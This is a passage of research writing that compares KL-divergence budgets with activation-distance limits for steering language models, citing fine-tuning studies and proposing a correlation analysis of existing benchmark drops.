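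These results favour KL over the distance that activations move, which is the relevant comparison when choosing between a KL budget and equal vector length. But Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task, not on neutral text. Fine-tuning also changes the weights gradually, whereas steering can push activations to values that never occurred in training.

Another fine-tuning study, *Retaining by Doing* (2025), found a weaker link. Across four Llama and Qwen models and three training tasks, the correlation between KL and the loss on other tasks was 0.52, or an R² of 0.27 for a straight line. The calculation estimated each KL from 100 examples and pooled all the models and tasks, so part of the difference could come from treating a nat as equivalent across models and tasks.

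Much of the data needed to check this for steering already exists. Raj measured off-target KL for every frozen setting, and ran GSM8K and WikiText-2 on the settings chosen under the 3-point limit. Correlating off-target KL with the drops in performance on these tests, within each model, would show whether KL predicts the drops better than relative strength does. This would require no new steered runs.
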